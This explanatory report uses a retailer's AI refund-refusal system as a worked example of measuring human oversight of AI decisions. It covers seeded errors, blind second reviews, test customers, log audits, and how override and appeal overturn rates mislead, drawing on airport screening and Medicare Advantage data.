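*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

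The value 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a change where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.70 and 0.85:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 118

The retailer needs about 118 seeds before the change and 118 after it, which takes eight weeks each time at 15 a week. With 60 in each round, it would have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement. To tell 70% from 75%, it would need almost 1,250 in each round, so this test is unlikely to reveal small gains at a small company.

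These calculations treat every seed as an independent trial. If one reviewer misses nearly all of theirs, the results are clustered by reviewer and the true uncertainty is larger. Estimates for individual reviewers are even less precise. Each of the eight reviewers sees only seven or eight seeds, and the confidence interval for someone who catches five of seven runs from 36% to 92%.

The false override rate *f* is the share of controls, the correct refusals, that reviewers wrongly overturn. If they overturn 6 of 300, *f* is 2%, with an interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. Across the 1,900 correct refusals in a normal week, that means about 38 refunds to customers who were not entitled to them, and possibly as few as 17 or as many as 82. Psychologists call such errors false alarms and call the catch rate the hit rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* uses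 the same terms for airport screening.

An overall rate of 70% can also hide a serious weakness. The invented results below add up to 42.

| Fault in the seeded refusal | Caught, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The system counted from dispatch instead of delivery | 11 |
| The system read a photograph of a broken item as undamaged | 10 |
| The system applied the deadline for unwanted goods to faulty ones | 9 |
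| The system used another customer's order record | 8 |
| The AI's summary left out evidence that is in the file | 4 |

With 12 cases of each kind, chance could easily explain the difference between 8 and 9, but probably not the difference between 11 and 4. The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the real errors involved missing evidence and the rest were evenly spread over the other kinds, the same reviewers would catch only about 56%. Equal numbers of each kind are good for finding weaknesses, but to estimate *s* the retailer should match the mix to its upheld complaints or weight the results afterwards.

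The retailer should also ask whether 70% is plausible, since its reviewers have time for only 800 full checks, which would catch about 40% of the errors if the cases were chosen at random. A quick look at the dates may be enough to find most mistakes, or the seeded errors may have been too easy to spot.

Some reviewers notice a mistake and approve the refusal anyway. Dong and colleagues allowed for this by recording how far participants agreed with each AI score and, separately, whether they changed their own score. The agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores fairly well. In a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct score, the error would have the lower rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A doubt that changes no decision doesn't help the customer, but the retailer needs to know about it. A reviewer who suspected an error and let it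 pass may need more time or a less hostile manager, and will learn little from a course on spotting errors.

### False threat images at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for much longer than customer service departments. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new baggage scanners from the US Federal Aviation Administration would randomly display fake images of items such as guns and record how staff responded. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces its principles to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

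The system, known as threat image projection, adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image, so the bag still gets a real check.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew that the system was monitoring their performance. To find out how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from weaker ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of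 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

These numbers depend on how much the screeners differ and do not transfer directly to refunds, but they show that seven or eight seeds reveal little about one reviewer. At the retailer's rate of about two seeds per reviewer a week, reaching 100 would take a year. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommend pooling data and using a large set of test items that represents the real threats.

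Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests, and their odds of finding it rose by almost half for each standard deviation in their score on the fictional images. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure a real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a retailer should not assume that reviewers who catch 70% of planted errors also catch 70% of genuine ones.

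The airport data had no usable false alarm rate because the system could not separate mistaken alarms from alarms on bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A refund team with controls will know more than the airport did about how often its reviewers raise false alarms.

### Objections to seeding

Seeding deceives staff, even if only about individual cases. Telling them that tests happen removes much of the deception, and the airport study suggests that scores remain informative when people know. Reviewers who know about the tests may still be more careful than usual, which is another reason to treat the measured catch rate as optimistic. Staff probably care more about what the company does with the results than about the secrecy. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The retailer should not do this, because its figures for individuals are mostly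 noise, and reviewers who fear the test may start overturning doubtful cases to be safe. Once the round is over, it can show the whole team each missed seed and the evidence that would have exposed it.

Seeding may also make errors easier to catch by making them unusually common, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Airports raise the rate on purpose. Real bombs almost never appear, so at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags to keep screeners alert and give them feedback. Refund errors are already common enough that a few seeds make little difference. With 15 seeds and 75 controls a week, the share of wrong refusals in the retailer's queue rises from 5% to 5.5%. If the retailer put all 60 seeds into a single day's queue of 400 refusals, the share would be 17%, and the catch rate would be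 a poor estimate of the rate on an ordinary day.

Staff can also learn to recognise the tests, and may then look for signs of a test instead of real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. For example, a weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The screeners found these problems in 65% of the images where the system had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had added one to a bag.

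Reviewers can recognise a refund test by details such as an order number out of sequence or a customer with no purchase history. Copying a complete old claim avoids more of these flaws than inserting a mistake into an invented one. After each round, the retailer can show reviewers a mix of test claims and real ones and ask which were tests. If they do no better than guessing, the test claims were realistic enough.

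It is harder to prevent staff from becoming familiar with the tests. At the airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189. Screeners may have improved or come to recognize the images, and the data could not show which. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. The retailer can likewise retire seeds that everyone catches and write new ones from recent complaints.

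### When the system fails by accident

When a company discovers that its AI system has been making a particular mistake for weeks, it can check the log to see what staff did about errors that nobody planted. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and is the exception that Green noted.

Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some scores that were too high or too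 low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were more likely to go against a label when it was wrong, even though doing so needed a supervisor's approval. The pattern was clearer for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Among the cases they investigated in that range, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underrated ones and 15% of the rest.

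The study shows that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but it does not show how often they caught wrong scores. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, and staff could have good reasons to investigate a family with a low score. They could also depart from a wrong score without noticing the fault, because a caller's alarming account could persuade them to investigate whatever the score. The effect on the family is the same, but staff who did not notice the fault would not report it.

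De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff resisted the wrong scores, but they point to working conditions as a possible explanation. Staff heard the original call and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool misread it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might do worse. The researchers used past data because deliberately showing false risk scores in real child welfare cases would be unethical. A refund team can run that kind of test with made-up claims, so no real customer is affected.

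The retailer can use accidental errors in its own system in the same way. Suppose its developers find that the system counted from dispatch for six weeks and wrongly proposed 240 refusals. Reviewers overturned 132 of them, or 55%, but in the seeded test they caught 11 of 12 refusals with the same fault. The difference would suggest that the seeds were easier than real cases or that reviewers took more care during test periods. The retailer would also know which 108 customers to repay.

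### Blind second decisions

In a blind second decision, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the AI's answer. This test uses real claims, so it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought of seeding. The retailer could run it each month:

1. Draw 300 refusals at random from those that reviewers approved.
2. Hide the AI's proposal and reason, along with the original reviewer's decision and notes.
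3. Give each case to a reviewer who has not seen it, with enough time for a full check.
4. Where the new reviewer would pay the refund, ask a senior colleague to settle the case without knowing who decided what.
5. Pay the customers whose refusals turn out to be wrong.

The fourth step is needed because a disagreement does not show which reviewer is right. Suppose the second reviewers would pay 14 of the 300 claims, and the senior colleague agrees with them in 5 cases. The other 9 are mistakes by the second reviewers. Five wrong refusals in 300 is 1.7%, with an interval from 0.7% to 3.8%. Since reviewers approve about 1,900 refusals a week, between 14 and 73 wrong ones reach customers each week.

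That range is wide despite 30 hours of reviewing because most approved refusals are correct, so a random sample contains few errors. Seeding gives more information about the catch rate from fewer cases, while the blind review estimates how many wrong refusals customers receive. The retailer can make the blind review more precise by combining several months, or by sampling more heavily from risky categories, such as refusals for lateness, and adjusting the total to account for this.

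The second reviewer can make the same mistake as the first. If the whole team wrongly believes that the returns deadline covers faulty goods, both reviewers will refuse the return of a cracked kettle and the test will record agreement. Both also work from the same file, so neither will see a courier's receipt that the customer never knew to send. Including a reviewer from another team, or a consumer lawyer for part of the sample, would help catch the team's mistaken belief. Reviewers will learn of the missing receipt only if somebody asks the customer.

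A variation on the test shows whether seeing the AI's proposal makes reviewers miss errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, lists signs of effective oversight that include how often reviewers catch seeded faults unaided and how often they disagree with the machine when they record a judgement before seeing its output. The retailer can assign the same seeded refusals at random to reviewers who see the proposal and reviewers who do not, giving both groups equal time. If those without it catch 85% and those with it catch 70%, reviewers know the policy well enough but seeing the proposal worsens their judgement, so more training on refund rules would do little good. If both groups catch 70%, the retailer should look at their knowledge, the evidence on the screen or the time they have.

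### Test customers

Test customers are trained callers who bring a valid claim that the AI system refuses and then try to get the decision changed. The retailer's auditors could order kettles through ordinary accounts and have the warehouse send cracked ones, so that callers can report the damage truthfully. The test continues only with the claims the system refuses. Callers use the same chatbot, telephone number and web forms as other customers, at different times of day and on weekends.

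Each caller follows a short script and keeps a record of when they asked for a person, when one answered, whether that person opened the claim, what they said they could do and what they decided. The caller then checks the bank account for two weeks. Suppose 40 callers produce these results:

| Stage | Callers who got this far |
|---|---|
| The AI system refused a valid claim | 40 |
| The caller reached a person | 34 |
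| That person, or a colleague they brought in, could change the decision | 22 |
| The person reversed the refusal | 18 |
| The full refund arrived within two weeks | 15 |

A company that measured only escalation would report success for 34 of the 40 callers, or 85%, but only 37.5% received their money, with an interval from 24% to 53%. The largest loss, 12 callers, occurred because staff lacked the power to help, so the retailer should deal with permissions before it pays for more training. The three refunds that never arrived suggest a fault that reviewers could not have seen on their own screens.

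The retailer should compare these notes with its own records. The ICO says organisations need to record whether a person asked for human intervention or contested an automated decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. If the log marks all 18 reversals as resolved, it is wrong about three of them, and probably about a similar proportion of real reversals.

Airports run both kinds of test, and Buser and colleagues warn against replacing covert tests with fictional images. The images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray, while someone carrying a real object can also test bag searches and pat-downs. Seeded refusals likewise test the reviewer's decision, while a test customer tests everything a real customer would have to go through after a refusal.

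Trained callers are patient, well prepared and sure that they are right. A customer who is ill, speaks little English or doubts their own claim will often give up earlier, so trained callers probably get better results than real customers do. Some scripts should therefore have the caller ask once, accept the first clear refusal and hang up. The method also costs too much per case to measure rare faults, and it does not cover customers who never complain.

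### Auditing the log

The log audit is the cheapest of the four tests if the software records enough. For each case, the retailer needs to know who reviewed it, when they opened and decided it, what evidence they opened, what the AI proposed and what the final decision was. The retailer doesn't have to deceive anyone, and the audit can cover every decision from the past year.

The retailer first compares the time reviewers spend on each case with the 6 minutes that a full check takes on average. If reviewers approved 40% of last month's refusals in under 30 seconds, they cannot have fully checked all of them. A single quick approval proves little, because a reviewer can confirm that a claim was nine months late by glancing at the right date. The retailer should look at the whole distribution of times, because a reviewer could average 2.4 minutes by spending about that long on every case,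 or by spending 10 minutes on a few and 10 seconds on the rest.

The next check is which evidence reviewers opened. Suppose they approved 600 refusals for lateness in a week but opened the delivery record in only 390. If the delivery date appears nowhere else, the reviewers could not have noticed in the other 210 cases that the system had counted from dispatch rather than delivery. This is stronger evidence than timing because it links a particular omission to a particular mistake.

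The retailer then compares how often each reviewer agrees with the AI. If most reviewers overturn about 13 of their 250 refusals a week and one overturns only one, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, as long as the software assigns cases at random. If that reviewer instead handles only simple claims, the difference may be harmless. The ICO's 2020 draft recommends identifying such outliers.

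Somebody also has to read a sample of the cases. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and calls for a mix of outcomes. At the retailer that would be 200 decisions a week, including approvals and overrides. The reader can check whether the stated reason matches the evidence, which the figures do not show.

The retailer can tell from a log that a reviewer did not look, but not whether a reviewer thought about what they saw. A case may stay open for six minutes while the reviewer does something else. Once staff learn that the retailer counts how often they open the delivery record, some will open it and close it unread. If reviewers open the record in every case but still miss seeded refusals with the wrong start date, the retailer will know that some are opening it without reading it.

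## Calculating an override rate and seeing what it hides

Last week the retailer's log showed 150 cases in which a reviewer did something other than approve the AI's refusal. Dividing 150 by the 2,000 reviewed refusals gives an override rate of 7.5%. That figure overstates how often reviewers overrode the AI, because in many of the 150 cases the customer never got a refund.

### What to count

Gaube and colleagues list several ways to intervene in an AI system's work, including correcting an output, flagging a case and escalating a decision. Software may well record all of these under one heading, such as "reviewer action". An intervention is an override only if it changes the decision and the change takes effect, so the retailer has to follow each case to its outcome.

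| What the reviewer did | Cases in the log | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a full refund | 93 | 89 (4 refunds never reached the customer) |
| Ordered a part refund, which arrived | 12 | 12 |
| Passed the case to a manager | 15 | 7 (the manager upheld the other 8 refusals) |
| Sent a voucher or reworded the letter, with the refusal unchanged | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 108 |

The override rate is therefore 108 ÷ 2,000, or 5.4%.

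A case that goes to a manager counts as one override, and only if the manager changes the decision. Until the manager answers, it counts as neither an override nor an approval. The retailer can't know within the week which refunds will fail to arrive, so each week's figure is provisional until a full billing cycle has passed. It should report the four failed refunds separately, because they point to a fault in the payment process and are not evidence about the reviewers' judgement.

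Part refunds count as overrides, but they need their own line because a refund of £20 to a customer entitled to £40 is logged as an override even though the customer is still £20 short. In this section's worked example, every part refund to a customer with a valid claim was for the right amount.

### What to divide by

After the review, the retailer sends 1,892 refusals. Suppose 50 of the customers refused object, and staff reverse the decision for 12 of them. The retailer can calculate three very different percentages from the same week.

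| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI decisions that reviewers changed | 108 ÷ 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Share of reviewed decisions that reviewers changed (the override rate) | 108 ÷ 2,000 | 5.4% |
| Share of contested refusals that staff reversed (the overturn rate) | 12 ÷ 50 | 24% |

A company could publish the 1.1% to make its AI system look accurate, or the 24% to make itself look responsive. Both figures are correct, but the 1.1% includes the 8,000 approvals that nobody reviewed, as if reviewers had agreed with them. Such a percentage means little unless the company also publishes the two numbers used to calculate it.

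The override rate also depends on the mix of cases in the denominator. If the retailer added 2,000 of the approvals to the review queue and reviewers changed none of them, the rate would halve to 2.7%, even though reviewers treated every refusal as before.

A real example comes from Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF reports that the insurer Elevance denied 4.2% of requests and UnitedHealth denied 12.8%. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth only 1.0, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. KFF found the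 same pattern at most of the large insurers.

### How errors and overrides fit together

Suppose reviewers check *N* decisions. Of these, *eN* are wrong and (1 − *e*)*N* are correct. Reviewers change a share *s* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, so the number of overrides is *eNs* + (1 − *e*)*Nf*. Dividing by *N* gives the override rate:

*r* = *e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The retailer's seeded test put the catch rate at 70% and the false override rate at 2%. At those rates, reviewers change 70 of the 100 wrong refusals and 38 of the 1,900 correct ones:

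*r* = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.035 + 0.019 = 0.054

More than a third of the 108 overrides are mistakes, even though reviewers leave 98% of correct refusals alone. This happens because correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Another team might pick 5.4% of the refusals at random and refund those customers without reading anything. Its catch rate and false override rate would both be 5.4%. The table compares this team's average week with the careful team's and with a week without review.

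| | Careful team | Random team | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong refusals | 70 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Overrides of correct refusals | 38 | 102.6 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 30 | 94.6 | 100 |
| Wrong outcomes, including wrong refunds | 68 | 197.2 | 100 |

The two teams have identical override rates, but the random team leaves almost three times as many wrong outcomes as the careful team and about twice as many as no review. An override rate alone therefore cannot show whether review works.

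Adding up wrong outcomes means choosing to weight mistaken refunds and mistaken refusals equally. A mistaken refund costs the retailer £40, while a mistaken refusal costs a customer £40 that the retailer owes them. Someone who counted only mistaken refusals would find the random team very slightly better than no overrides at all.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct, because each correct override removes one wrong outcome and each mistaken override adds one. The careful team's overrides are correct 65% of the time, and the random team's are correct 5% of the time.

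Two teams with the same override rate can differ widely in how many of their final decisions are right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. Depending on which 3 the person rejects, anywhere from 4 to all 10 of the final decisions are right. By the same reasoning, 108 overrides at the retailer could leave as few as 8 wrong outcomes or as many as 208. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that if the AI is right more than half the time, people who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones will, on average, do no better than the AI alone.

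A company that knows its system's error rate can draw one firm conclusion from the override rate. If overrides exceed twice the number of errors, most of the overrides must be mistakes, and review is creating more wrong outcomes than it corrects. For the retailer, that threshold is 200 overrides a week, an override rate of 10%.

### Estimating the error rate from the override rate

With estimates of *s* and *f* from seeded tests, the retailer can rearrange the formula to find the error rate. Since *r* − *f* = *e*(*s* − *f*):

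*e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With the careful team's figures, this is (0.054 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.034 ÷ 0.68, or 5%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive, when the test misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Here the reviewers' judgment corresponds to the test, an override to a positive result, and a wrong refusal to the disease.

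The method gives no answer when *s* equals *f*, as with the random team, where both are 5.4% and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. It is also unreliable for a team that is only slightly better than random. Ten extra overrides in a week could easily happen by chance. If *s* is 10% and *f* is 5%, they would raise the estimated error rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the careful team.

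Uncertainty about *f* is the more common problem. The seeded test gave a range of 0.9% to 4.3% for *f*. With the other inputs unchanged, those two values give error rates of 6.5% and 1.7%, or 130 and 33 wrong refusals a week. Varying *s* across its range, from about 57% to 80%, only moves the estimate from 6.1% to 4.4%. The estimate is more sensitive to *f*, again because correct refusals are so numerous. A change of one percentage point in *f* changes the number of overrides by 19 a week, while the same change in *s* changes it by one. Adding correct refusals to the test claims would therefore improve the estimate more than adding seeded errors. If the retailer believed that *f* was 6%, the formula would return a negative error rate, which would show that the inputs are inconsistent.

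Any bias in the test also biases the estimate. Seeded errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, which would make the test overstate the reviewers' catch rate and the estimate understate the AI system's error rate. If the true catch rate were 50% instead of 70%, the same override rate would imply an error rate of 7.1%.

The blind second decisions provide an independent check. In that test, about 1.7% of the refusals that reviewers had approved turned out to be wrong. The formula gives a similar rate of 1.6%, or 30 wrong refusals among 1,892. If the two figures had differed widely, the retailer would have had reason to distrust the seeds.

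### Overturn rates on appeal

A company that reviews decisions only after customers object has an overturn rate but no override rate in this sense. At the retailer, staff overturned 24% of contested refusals, but only 1.6% of the refusals sent to customers were wrong.

The difference comes from who objects. Suppose 12 of the 30 wrongly refused customers objected, along with 38 of the 1,862 correctly refused customers, and staff decided all 50 cases correctly. Wrongly refused customers were then about 20 times as likely to object, so errors were far more common among the contested refusals than among the rest. The other 18 wrongly refused customers did not object. The overturn rate can also change while the refusals stay the same. If a simpler complaint form brought in 100 more objections from customers with no valid claim, the rate would fall from 24% to 8%.

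Medicare Advantage has this selection problem nationally. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed, according to KFF. The figures include all denials, whether people or software made them.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the newest overturn rate lower, at 67% for 2025, when insurers denied 12% of standard requests. The 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so the lower rate does not show that insurers became stricter on appeal. The rules also let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so 2024 remains the latest year with a figure for the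 share of denials appealed. An insurer that reports overturning 0% does not have to disclose whether it received any appeals.

In 2024, patients appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or 9.3% of all denials. Nobody tested the 88.5% that went unappealed, so even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 9.3% and 97.8%. The figures therefore don't show that 80.7% of all denials were wrong, or that the unappealed denials were right because patients accepted them.

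Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so the denial may have been correct when issued. Insurers also have a reason to overturn their own denials. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds one, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's official star rating (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, 2026).

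Measuring the error rate of all denials requires checking a random sample of them. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General sampled 250 prior authorization denials by 15 of the largest insurers from the first week of June 2019. Specialists in coverage rules reviewed the files, with doctors where necessary. The office estimated that 13.3% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). It had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016. The years differ, and the older figure includes refusals to pay for care already given, but much of the gap probably arises because appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials.

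Within three months, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of their denials of requests that met the rules. Whenever a patient or doctor appealed one of these denials in the sample, the insurer reversed it, but most people did not appeal.

Even the 13.3% depends on what counts as wrong. Some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the inspectors could not determine whether Medicare's administrators would allow such criteria. A retailer would face the same difficulty if its policy did not specify when the 30 days begin.

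Later figures from the same office, covering care after a hospital stay in June 2024, show how misleading it can be to compare overturn rates. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
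| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Decisions about skilled nursing look far worse than the others by overturn rate, but the share of all denials that were reversed differs much less between them. The 95% overturn rate is still alarming, and HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) raises concern about the denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rate is a good reason to review a sample of those denials, but it doesn't measure how many of them were wrong.

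### Comparing the first answer, the advice and the final answer

The catch rate does not show whether a reviewer who approved a wrong refusal overlooked the error or noticed it and deferred to the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by recording a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. They then calculate two measures:

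- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept a correct first answer, out of all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.
- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the correct answer, out of all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

The retailer can apply this to its 60 seeded errors and 300 correct refusals by hiding the AI's proposal until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Suppose these are the results:

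| Test claims | First answer was "refund" | Still "refund" after seeing the AI's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 wrong refusals | 50 | 42 |
| 300 correct refusals | 15 | 6 |

Relative self-reliance is 42 ÷ 50, or 84%. Relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 15, or 60%, because reviewers rightly dropped 9 of their 15 mistaken refunds. The catch rate is still 70% and the false override rate still 2%, but the retailer now knows that reviewers overlooked 10 of the 18 missed errors from the start and got the other 8 right before changing their decision to match the AI's. Training might help with the errors reviewers overlooked, and the retailer could address the others by having a colleague decide whenever a reviewer abandons a refund after seeing the AI's proposal.

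Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The retailer's reviewers meet this standard, since they and the AI together produce 68 wrong outcomes in a normal week, compared with 100 for the AI alone. The reviewers' first answers alone would produce about 112, made up of 17 wrong refusals and 95 wrong refunds. Customers with valid claims might not consider the reliance appropriate, because the combination wrongly refuses 30 of them and the reviewers alone would wrongly refuse about 17.

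Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
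| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |

People who saw only the advice switched about equally often whether it was good or bad, much like the random team at the retailer. They gave up a wrong answer for good advice 29.6% of the time and a right answer for bad advice 28.1% of the time. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that they could. People who also saw explanations distinguished somewhat better, at 38.9% and 30.6%. Either measure can look good by itself, since someone who never changes their mind scores 100% on self-reliance.

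Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. At the retailer, this excludes the 10 errors that reviewers overlooked from the start. A team could score 100% on both measures and still approve many wrong refusals, so the measures can supplement the catch rate but not replace it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed standard for measuring reliance. Ten used the two measures above, ten used an older approach that judges only the final answer against the advice, and two used a third that measures whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Several also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, which has the same weakness as an override rate. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people, so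 typical scores for experienced refund staff are unknown.

A single overall score can hide the cases that matter most. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain. A company that looked only at the overall score could conclude that explanations helped people catch errors, which the experiment did not find.

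Reviewers also can't always score 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the person's judgement with the AI's recommendation. If the only proof of a late delivery is a receipt at the customer's home, even a perfect reviewer would approve the refusal, and the retailer should not count that case against the team.

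Asking reviewers for a first answer also changes their task. They normally see the AI's proposal immediately, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. The retailer can use the two-step test occasionally to learn why reviewers miss errors, but it should estimate *s* and *f* from test claims that reviewers see in the usual way.

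## What a low override rate can mean

Some months later, the retailer's override rate has fallen from 5.4% to 3.0%. With 2,000 refusals a week, that is a drop from 108 overrides a week to 60, which chance alone would almost never produce. The refund team's manager wants to tell the board that the AI system has improved.

A 3% override rate fits the formula that links the four rates if the system has improved, but also if reviewers are catching far fewer of its errors, which is much worse. If reviewers still catch 70% of wrong refusals and overturn 2% of correct ones, the system's error rate must have fallen to (0.030 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02), or about 1.5%. If the system still gets 5% of its refusals wrong and reviewers still overturn 2% of correct ones, the catch rate must have fallen to (0.030 − 0.95 × 0.02) ÷ 0.05, or 22%.

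| Average week | Before the drop | If the AI system improved | If reviewing got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 22% |
| Overrides | 108 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals proposed | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 30 | 9 | 78 |

A change in the false override rate alone cannot explain the drop. If reviewers stopped overturning correct refusals and nothing else changed, the override rate would fall only to 3.5%. If their catch rate also fell to 60%, the override rate would be 3.0%, so another possible explanation is that the team has become more reluctant to pay anyone.

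### Rival explanations

A low override rate has six common explanations, including an accurate AI system. More than one may be true at once, and each would produce a different pattern in the retailer's data.

| Explanation | What the retailer should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The AI system makes few mistakes | Reviewers still catch seeded errors, and staff uphold few objections |
| Reviewers rubber-stamp, approving refusals without examining them | Many approvals take seconds, delivery records stay unopened, and reviewers miss seeded errors |
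| Reviewers lack power or time | Overrides disappear above the refund limit or on the busiest days |
| Overriding is laborious, or the company punishes it | Reviewers recognise errors in a private exercise but approve similar ones in the queue, and rates differ from manager to manager |
| Hard cases never reach reviewers | The queue is smaller or simpler, and most upheld objections concern claims that nobody reviewed |
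| Staff change decisions outside the review software | Customers receive refunds on claims that the log lists as refused |

Rubber-stamping and lack of time both produce fast approvals, so they look much alike in a log. The retailer can tell them apart by giving a few reviewers the full six minutes per case for a week. If those reviewers still approve most refusals in 20 seconds, lack of time does not explain the fast approvals.

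A change in the queue can lower the override rate even if reviewers work as before. Suppose the retailer stops sending 800 of the weekly refusals to review, including all those for lateness, because it considers them too simple to need it. These contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers now see 1,200 refusals with 30 errors. At their usual catch and false override rates, they overturn about 44, so the override rate falls to 3.7%, but the number of wrong refusals that reach customers rises from 30 to 79.

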